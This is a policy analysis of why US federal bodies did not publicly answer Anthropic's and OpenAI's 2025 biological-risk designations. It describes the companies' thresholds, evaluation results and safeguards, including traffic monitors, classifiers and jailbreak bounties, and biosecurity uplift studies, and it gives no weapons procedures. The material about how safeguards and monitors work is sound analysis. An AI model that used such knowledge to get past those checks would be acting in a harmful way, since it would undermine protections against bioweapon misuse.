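# Why the US government did not publicly answer the biological-risk designations that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2025

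## The two designations and the federal bodies that could have answered them

In 2025 two American AI companies each released a product after telling the public that it might help people with little training make biological weapons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced this about Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did so on 17 July about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks on a virtual computer. Both companies had published safety policies that tie stronger protections to certain levels of dangerous capability. A designation is a developer's decision to treat a model as having reached, or possibly having reached, such a level.

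No public answer to either designation from the White House or a federal agency in 2025 has come to light. The federal government has prepared for biological attack for decades, and several of its agencies employ people to assess this kind of threat, so the lack of a known answer needs explaining. Any explanation has to begin with the companies' claims, which were more guarded than a headline about AI and bioweapons would suggest.

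### The announcements of May and July

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections against misuse and theft that its policy requires above the baseline. Every earlier Claude model had run on the baseline, ASL-2, and so did Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched alongside Opus 4. The launch post, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), dated 22 May, presented Opus 4 mainly as a tool for programmers and mentioned the new protections only in its closing lines. Anthropic gave the details in a separate notice and in a longer document from the same month, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

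OpenAI's designation was harder to overlook. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) has a separate section on biological risk, which states that the company would treat the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that no earlier OpenAI product had carried that classification, and its story mentioned the possible bioweapon in the first sentence. Officials who followed the business press had the news by then.

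### What the thresholds mean

Both thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as a search engine.

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version that took effect eight days before the launch, compares what an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge could achieve with full use of the model and with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The policy's summary requires help with creating or obtaining weapons *and* with deploying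 them, but the appendix joins the verbs with "or", so help with a single stage might be enough.

OpenAI's threshold is similar but covers only biological and chemical weapons, because OpenAI handles nuclear and radiological weapons separately. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it can give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have given. The framework is reserved for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

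The 2025 designations concerned amateurs and weapons that already exist, but each company also has a higher threshold. Anthropic's next level concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme, and the company told Fortune (2025) that its tests had ruled out the need for protections above ASL-3. OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers models that experts could use to develop a dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention.

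### From test to release

Under Anthropic's policy, staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. If it is, they map how an attacker could use it, test it on tasks that stand in for steps in weapons work, and forecast how much later improvements might raise the results. They use versions without the usual safety training, because an attacker might get around it. They record the findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide.

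Those two must establish that the model is far enough below the threshold. If they cannot, the company must act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic then applies the ASL-3 safeguards, documents them in a second report, and confirms that the model does not need the next level up, after which it may release the model. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model requires more than the baseline. It is unclear from the text whether that promise covers a model whose requirement Anthropic had not yet settled.

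OpenAI's process is similar but includes a review by a committee. OpenAI sets in advance the automated test scores that would indicate a model may have crossed the threshold, and the test results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and weighs the scores together with all the other evidence. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. Once a model counts as High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group advises on whether they do, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

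Neither policy gives a public authority a say in any of these steps. Each company sets its own thresholds, makes the finding, chooses the safeguards and decides on release.

The designations had practical consequences. Anthropic switched on classifiers for Opus 4, which are separate language models that monitor traffic in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the protections. To prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it put in place more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

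OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse weapons requests and ran all of its traffic through two monitors. A fast one picks out anything about biology, and a slower one judges whether the content is dangerous. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the account of tests and safeguards that OpenAI published with the product, adds that the company bans users who try to create a biological threat and may report extreme cases to law enforcement.

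### Precaution, and release on the same day

Neither company claimed that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, that it was still evaluating the model, and that it might return to the baseline if the results allowed. A designation on these grounds is a precaution against a danger that the developer has not shown to exist.

Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 partly as preparation and partly in response to test results, and it did not specify how much each counted. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to apply the protections to its next top model, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before its own policy required them, and to start refining them. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, and some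 outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. An official could reasonably have read the decision either way, and would have had little reason to respond if it was only preparation.

OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent High without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, as the company acknowledged in both the system card and the accompanying web page. But its earlier models had already been close to the High level, and the new one was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that several seemingly minor improvements can together bring a model to that level, and that it was safer to act before anyone could identify which improvement had done so. It later treated gpt-5-thinking, part of its GPT-5 system, as High too, which suggests that the label was becoming normal for its leading models.

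The two formulas differ more than they appear to, because a company may be unable to rule out a danger it thinks unlikely, or may lack definitive evidence of one it thinks probable. Neither company gave a probability, and outsiders could not easily estimate one, because Anthropic withheld the specifics of the attacks it had in mind to avoid encouraging them, and OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report. Federal agencies with cleared staff were better placed than the public to ask for the unpublished details.

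Both products reached customers on the day they were announced. Anthropic released Opus 4 to paying subscribers and to software developers, who could use it through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. OpenAI started with Pro subscribers on 17 July and added Plus and Team subscribers over the following days, but customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. If the government learned of the designations from the announcements, it could therefore have answered only after the products' release had begun.

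### The federal bodies

Responsibility for AI and for biological threats was split among at least half a dozen offices, and no single agency was in charge of the question. Each office could have given a different kind of answer.

The White House could have spoken for the whole government. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafts federal policy on science, AI and laboratory safety, so it was the natural office to give a policy answer, such as a statement that the companies' precautions were adequate or a proposal to make some of them compulsory. The National Security Council, which coordinates the security agencies, could have called for a joint assessment of the two models and had an unclassified version published.

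A technical answer would most likely have come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models and works with their developers. The department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, after Anthropic's announcement but before OpenAI's. CAISI could have published its own evaluation of either model or recorded whether it agreed with the designation. It was also the federal body closest to the evidence, since OpenAI had given it early access to prototypes of ChatGPT agent to test the safeguards.

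Three departments hold much of the government's knowledge of the weapons themselves. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, where scientists can study weapons using classified information that no AI company has. It could have checked the companies' findings against that information. The Department of Homeland Security deals with chemical and biological threats inside the country and could have issued an advisory to local authorities and industry. The Department of Health and Human Services funds biomedical research, helps regulate the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and has issued guidance on synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA carry out on orders and customers. Screening matters because a novice with good instructions from a chatbot still needs materials. The department could have tightened its guidance and cited the two designations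 as the reason.

None of these bodies had the power to license an AI model or delay its release on safety grounds, but they did not need that power to comment.

### What would count as an answer

In this report, a public federal response is a published statement or action by the White House or an executive agency that addresses one of the designations. General policy on biological risk counts only if it addresses what Anthropic or OpenAI had announced; mentioning AI is not enough. Private briefings, letters from members of Congress, and the companies' own accounts of their dealings with agencies do not count. Even a single paragraph from CAISI saying that it had looked at the evidence for Opus 4 and saw no need for further steps would count.

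People outside government did comment. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive proof and presented its approach as a model for other developers. An agency could have published something equally mild with little difficulty.

There are four possible explanations for the silence, and more than one may be true. Perhaps no answer was needed, because the two companies had reported an uncertainty, had already acted on it, and had not shown that anyone was in greater danger. Officials may have accepted self-governance, in which developers set, apply and enforce their own safety thresholds without a legal duty to do so, and considered the companies' safeguards a sufficient response. The agencies may instead have handled the designations privately, through briefings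 and tests, and seen no reason to publish. Or they may have neglected the designations under the opportunity-first agenda, this report's term for the second Trump administration's preference in 2025 for faster AI development and adoption over new safety requirements.

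## What federal bodies said in public from May to December 2025

Federal officials spoke publicly about AI and biological weapons several times between May and December 2025. They also spoke about Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are not known to have addressed either designation. Even in their closest statements, they did not discuss biological risk together with either company.

### How far the search went

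The search for public federal responses had gaps and may have missed one. It covered the Commerce Department's announcement of CAISI in June, the White House's AI Action Plan in July, reports of President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September, a notice from the same month about CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of the press coverage of OpenAI's designation. It also included one web search for remarks by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

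There was no such search for remarks by Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, by Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, or by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Nor did the search extend to White House press briefings or to the Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services departments. (Hearings in Congress would not have counted.)

These gaps matter more for minor statements than for major ones. Later accounts of AI and biosecurity would probably have mentioned a formal White House statement or a published CAISI assessment of either model. A one-line reply at a press briefing or a paragraph on an Energy Department web page could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that no prominent federal statement on either designation is known, but not the claim that no official ever commented.

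News coverage from July weakly supports the same conclusion. Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), published the day after the launch, quoted two OpenAI employees and no federal official. Four days later, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) repeated a remark from Transformer, a publication about AI, that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies", and it included no federal comment either. Neither outlet reported asking an agency for comment, so perhaps nobody had asked.

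Two accounts from 2026 make it even less likely that a federal body made a prominent statement. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a Washington Post article from August, describes OpenAI's findings from summer 2025 and the company's private briefings for officials. It also quotes a White House official on the administration's record, but it mentions no public federal reply from 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), an overview updated on 16 November 2026, lists federal policies and the companies' own frameworks and mentions no reply either. However, the overview is short and omits the 2025 designations, so the Congressional Research Service may not have looked for a reply.

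### The Commerce Department in June

The first relevant federal statement came on 3 June, twelve days after Anthropic released Opus 4, when Lutnick announced the change from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), the department described the new centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. It would develop its methods with OSTP, the intelligence agencies and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

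In these evaluations CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Anthropic had just acted on a risk that it had not demonstrated, so one could read "demonstrable" as a hint that CAISI would leave precautionary designations alone. An official could equally have cited the sentence as a reason to examine Opus 4 and publish the result, because the department gave biosecurity as an example of a demonstrable risk.

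Lutnick did not mention Anthropic. In his quoted remarks, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The reorganisation presumably took longer than twelve days to prepare, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Opus 4 prompted it.

### What the AI Action Plan ordered

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement and two months after Anthropic's. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction, Rubio as the president's national security adviser. The three could have spoken for the White House on science, AI and security, and the plan covered all of these subjects. One would expect to find any considered answer to the designations from that summer in the plan.

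In the introduction, the signatories wrote that the country must keep its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and must watch for new risks from AI. This is one of three principles for the whole plan. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections address the same two dangers, misuse and theft, but the signatories did not make that connection.

The plan ends with biosecurity. The White House acknowledged that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" and set out three actions, two of which deal with the supply of genetic material. It wanted every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers and equipment with robust synthesis screening, and agencies to enforce this instead of relying on voluntary attestation.

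It also told OSTP to bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Melissa Hopkins explains why this is necessary in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A buyer can split a dangerous DNA sequence into fragments, order them from different companies and assemble them afterwards, and no supplier can tell that its fragment is part of something larger. Hopkins recommends a database run by a third party so that suppliers don't see one another's orders, though it would probably need money from Congress.

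Only the remaining action in the biosecurity passage concerns AI models directly, since screening would not help anyone judge a model. It called for CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions to build AI evaluations related to national security and keep them up to date.

The same order appears a page earlier, in the part of the plan most closely related to the designations, a passage on testing the most advanced models. The White House wrote that such systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and its areas of concern included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead evaluations for these risks with the developers and with agencies that had relevant expertise. The White House also wanted the agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and CAISI to assess rival countries' AI systems.

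This passage describes the danger as still to come, although the companies had treated it as possibly present. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had written that "the risk is very real" in a post that Nolan quoted, though he too conceded that OpenAI could not be sure. The White House was interested in the risks of American models partly because they were likely to be a "preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess. That is a sensible reason to test them, but it directs attention to other countries' future models and away from the two products that Americans could already buy.

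The White House told CAISI to evaluate American models for weapons risks but did not mention publishing the evaluations. CAISI could therefore have carried out every instruction on those risks without telling the public what it thought of Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. In a separate passage on free speech, the White House did tell CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

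The White House did not name Anthropic or OpenAI in the plan, or cite a finding by any AI company. The footnotes mostly cite statutes, executive orders and other government documents. The White House could have cited company findings. Hopkins, commenting on the same evaluation order, pointed readers to developers' system cards as examples of extensive biological testing.

The plan's main biosecurity measures did not come from the designations either. Hopkins traces the screening requirement to a May 2025 executive order on biological research, which renewed part of a Biden order that Trump had revoked. She finds precedents for the evaluation of frontier models in the announcement of CAISI and in an earlier national security memorandum on AI. Her centre had recommended several of the measures before the plan came out.

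Timing may explain part of the omission. Trump had ordered the plan in his first days in office, and six days would have been very little time to add a reply to OpenAI, but the drafters had two months to mention Opus 4.

### Trump at the United Nations

In his address to the UN General Assembly on 23 September, Trump called on every nation to join the United States in "ending the development of biological weapons once and for all" (Washington Times, 2025). He also promised an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this declaration unexpected. It surprised disarmament specialists because Washington had opposed verification mechanisms for the treaty for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin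 gruel, indeed* recalls. That title suggests the website found little substance in the proposal.

Two months after the launch of ChatGPT agent, President Trump talked about the dangers of AI and of biological weapons in the same speech. He said AI could pose a huge threat if it did not receive proper attention, according to *Trump called on all countries to stop developing biological weapons*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

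In the passages that these outlets reported, however, he treated AI as a means of enforcing a treaty between governments, and he blamed reckless laboratory experiments for the pandemic. Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about an amateur who gets help from a commercial AI product. A system for checking whether states keep a treaty would probably do little about such a person. The speech is evidence that the White House took biological weapons seriously enough to raise them at the General Assembly, but not that it had a view on either model.

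### Statements that named the companies

Two days after the speech, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published a short notice titled *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It is the only federal statement found that names both companies. NIST wrote that CAISI had worked with them to "identify security issues with their advanced AI systems" and to improve the measurement of AI security, in partnership with UK AISI. It said the companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

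The notice does not mention biology, weapons or either designation. NIST described CAISI's scientists as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity. It traced their assignment to the AI Action Plan, in which, it wrote, Trump had tasked CAISI with protecting the private sector from security risks such as "malicious cyber actors". That wording matches a passage in the plan about defending American AI companies and their inventions, not the passage about testing models for weapons risks. NIST thus presented CAISI as helping the companies make their products more secure, and did not suggest that CAISI might also be checking whether those products were dangerous.

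The phrase "security issues" is broad enough to include flaws that let someone get past a filter on weapons questions, and CAISI may well have found such flaws. But someone who knew only NIST's public notice would have had no reason to connect CAISI's work with biological weapons.

In October Sacks, a White House official, responded angrily to Anthropic's warnings about AI. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), he argued that too many people were pretending that AI could not threaten humanity. On 14 October, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks had replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation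 to a company's own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups.

This post shows at most how one influential adviser regarded Anthropic's motives, so it does not amount to a government answer to the designation. Sacks may have thought the warning about Opus 4 was also fear-mongering, but he was replying to an essay about AI in general, almost five months after the designation, and his reported complaint was about state laws. He also did not extend the accusation to OpenAI, which had made much the same claim about its own product.

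A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks had denied targeting the company and had pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. The approval suggests that officials trusted the product for their own work, but it has no bearing on whether someone else could use it to help poison people.

### What the government published in 2024

Less than a year earlier, the same office, under its old name, had been much more forthcoming. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published results from their joint tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed the model's capabilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, as well as the effectiveness of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access before the model's release.

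Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published them on 19 November, in an overview for general readers and a technical report of more than 40 pages. In December the two institutes also published an overview and a technical report on OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes a disclaimer and a note on the limitations of the results near the beginning.

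These publications are relevant to the government's silence in 2025 because the office evidently could test a model's biological capabilities and publish the results within weeks, under an arrangement with the developer. It had also found wording that let it report results without vouching for them.

The government published biological test results for a model that ran under Anthropic's baseline protections, but no similar report is known for Opus 4, whose biological risk Anthropic could not rule out.

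The search did not include a check of NIST's publications for an evaluation of Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, so it is likely but not certain that NIST published none. The September notice is indirect evidence that it did not. In that notice, NIST publicized its recent work with both companies and referred readers to the companies' websites, but mentioned no report of its own. However, the notice was about security, and NIST need not have listed everything that CAISI had published.

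Two reports in two months do not establish a regular practice. The institute was young and might have stopped publishing under any administration, for example because developers objected or the results became too sensitive. If the 2024 reports have no later counterpart, the change still needs explaining, but those reports alone cannot show who decided on it or why.

### The White House's defence in August 2026

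More than a year after the designations, the White House defended its record on AI and biology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, an unnamed official wrote in an email that the administration's commitment to addressing these risks was "clear and ongoing". The official said the White House had been "developing policy for over a year" and gave the Action Plan as an example. In the email, the official did not address the reporters' questions about staffing changes.

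The dates are right, since the plan was thirteen months old by then. It would also be unfair to blame the official for not mentioning Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because the article does not indicate that anyone had asked about them. But the defence does not settle whether a general policy can serve as an answer to a particular warning.

A defender of the administration could argue that its policies were themselves an answer to the designations. Governments usually deal with dangers by making rules, and few people expect them to comment on product launches. Better screening would hinder an amateur who had used a foreign model whose developer had never designated anything. The White House had also told CAISI to evaluate advanced models for weapons risks, which gave a federal body the job of finding out whether companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were right to worry. Officials who had taken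 these steps might reasonably have thought that a separate statement would add little.

This is good evidence that the White House did not ignore biological risk from AI, but poor evidence that it answered the designations. An answer has to depend in some way on the thing it answers, and the origins of the Action Plan's biosecurity measures suggest that the White House would have published much the same text if neither company had designated anything. A reader could not learn from the plan whether the government agreed with Anthropic or thought OpenAI's safeguards adequate. Neither the plan nor the later email therefore qualifies as a public federal response under the definition used here.

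The White House did not release the screening policy until 5 November 2026. The policy placed duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA and their customers but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, not necessarily on developers of AI models.

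## Whether the evidence called for a public answer

The simplest explanation for the silence is that both designations were precautions, so officials had no finding to answer. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

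A public reply would also have carried risks for the agency. Confirming the danger would have meant claiming more than the developer had, and reassuring the public would have meant vouching for a product on evidence that the developer itself thought insufficient. An official facing that choice might well have preferred to say nothing.

But Kaplan also told Perrigo that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a pandemic virus with the model's help, which is much more alarming than an open question. Whether officials could reasonably have thought there was nothing to answer therefore depends on the test results, many of which the two companies published.

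### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial with human participants, described in its *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's tests that accompanied the release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

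The internet group scored 25% on average, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had tested in an earlier round, raised scores by a factor of 1.53 under the updated grading scheme.

Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's factor was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. This was sensible, because the groups were tiny and the margins of error were 13 points either way. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the factor would have reached 2.8.

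The trial could not have reached the upper cut-off, because the internet group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone who used Opus 4 would have given a factor of only 4. It could have cleared the model or left the matter open, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous by Anthropic's main measure, so an official waiting for a positive finding would not have got one from this trial.

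All the participants also made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic considered written plans a much weaker test than a real attempt, which requires materials, practical skill and persistence. It admitted that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days, using versions with and without safety training. They reported substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. But they found that Opus 4 still made critical errors, which would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

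The most worrying result in the document comes from a test without human participants. Anthropic gave Opus 4 two long virology tasks developed with outside specialists. Anthropic considered a score below 50% no cause for concern, and counted a score above 80% towards a finding that a model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. The company wrote that these results raised its level of concern, but it did not treat the 83% as conclusive. That score was the model's best of five attempts, and a novice may not know which of the five answers is best.

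Other results gave less reason for concern. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic thought this test was unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

The results show that the model was clearly more capable than its predecessor. It came close to Anthropic's threshold on one measure and exceeded it on another. The results do not establish that a novice could have built a weapon with it. The public record is incomplete because Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish.

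### The tests of ChatGPT agent

The evidence for OpenAI's designation was weaker, at least for its most quotable result. OpenAI had a contractor recruit people with backgrounds in science and technology but not biology, and gave them two one-hour quizzes about making biological weapons. Each quiz covered one of two known biological threats. Participants took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent as well.

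On the first threat, people without the agent averaged 44.7% and people with it averaged 50.5%. On the second, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Between 33 and 48 people took each version.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Judging by the published margins of error, 0.6 corresponds to roughly 14 percentage points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than that, found no statistically significant result, and concluded that the agent had not had a large effect on people's ability to answer.

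This conclusion is probably right, but the lack of significance is a poor reason for it. The test assumes that the effect is no larger than 0.6 and gives a significant result only if the data make that assumption implausible. If the true effect had been exactly 0.6, which OpenAI called large, the result would still have been non-significant about 95 times in 100 at the usual 5% threshold. The p-values of 0.95 and 0.99 are better evidence, because they were that high only as a result of the observed differences being well below 0.6. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is fair evidence that it was.

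None of this rules out an effect smaller than the 14-point benchmark. A rough calculation from the published margins gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −3 to +15 points on the first quiz and −13 to +11 on the second. The first result is therefore consistent with an agent that slightly lowered scores or one that raised them by a third. If the agent really added about 7 points, half the benchmark, an ordinary test for any improvement would more likely than not have failed to detect it with groups of this size. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice. The company did not translate that into quiz points, and it might well be less than 14.

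The quiz study is also limited as evidence about the designation. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reported the study among its tests of safeguards. Similar scores with and without the agent could mean that the model had little useful information to offer, or that it had a lot and the safeguards blocked it. Either would be good news for public safety, and OpenAI cited the study as reassurance about the released product. But the designation concerned what the model could do without safeguards, which the study cannot show.

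OpenAI relied partly on SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, to assess ChatGPT agent's underlying ability. SecureBio's staff used a version without safety training. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, whereas o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

This is only suggestive. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty, if its chances were the same on every question. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a new model had more room to look better than worse. On 15 hard virology questions, ChatGPT agent failed where o3 had failed. Overall, SecureBio judged that the agent performed at about o3's level except where it could find and combine many sources. The testers thought it had some new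 abilities there that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

OpenAI also invited seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, and rated it as equal to a specialist on questions that tested knowledge rather than the use of tools. They found considerable uplift, but expected it to go mostly to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, rather than to the novices whom the threshold concerns. Novices would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

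### Novices in a real laboratory

The companies' human studies tested what people could write down, but making a weapon also takes laboratory work. In February 2026, more than half a year after the designations, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with that work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included Opus 4 but apparently not ChatGPT agent, and they ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous material. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They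 worked without instruction, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains the slightly lower rate with AI.

This result does not prove that officials were right to stay calm, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

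After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced success, had no effect, or well over doubled it. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

The researchers found further signs that the AI helped. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, and this group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials.

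The upper limit of 2.62 is not comparable with Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, because the cut-off concerned the quality of written plans and the laboratory trial measured success at single tasks for which the materials were already in the building. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since newer tools and more practised users might do better. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of their funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

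Studies of computer-based work found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The groups were small, with 10 people in one part of the study and 47 in the other. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which was released halfway through the study.

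The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, obtained a similar result. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds overstate the change when success is common, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The institute also mentioned internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it gave no numbers.

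Models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a great deal with written tasks and a little with laboratory work, though the size of the laboratory benefit is very uncertain. This broadly supports the companies' decision to describe the danger as unproven. But no official could have relied on these studies in the summer of 2025, when the laboratory trial was still running and the public evidence consisted mainly of the companies' own small tests.

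### Why an unproven danger might still need an answer

In other fields, governments warn the public well before they have proof, whereas the argument for silence is that uncertainty is a reason to wait. A weather service, for example, issues a hurricane watch when a storm may arrive, because people would have too little time to prepare if it waited until it was sure.

Adler (2025) made an argument of this kind in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, a week after the release of Opus 4. He had led OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities and designed some of the industry's first tests for biological weapons. He wrote that researchers had conceived of such tests as an early warning system, and that the system had now gone off.

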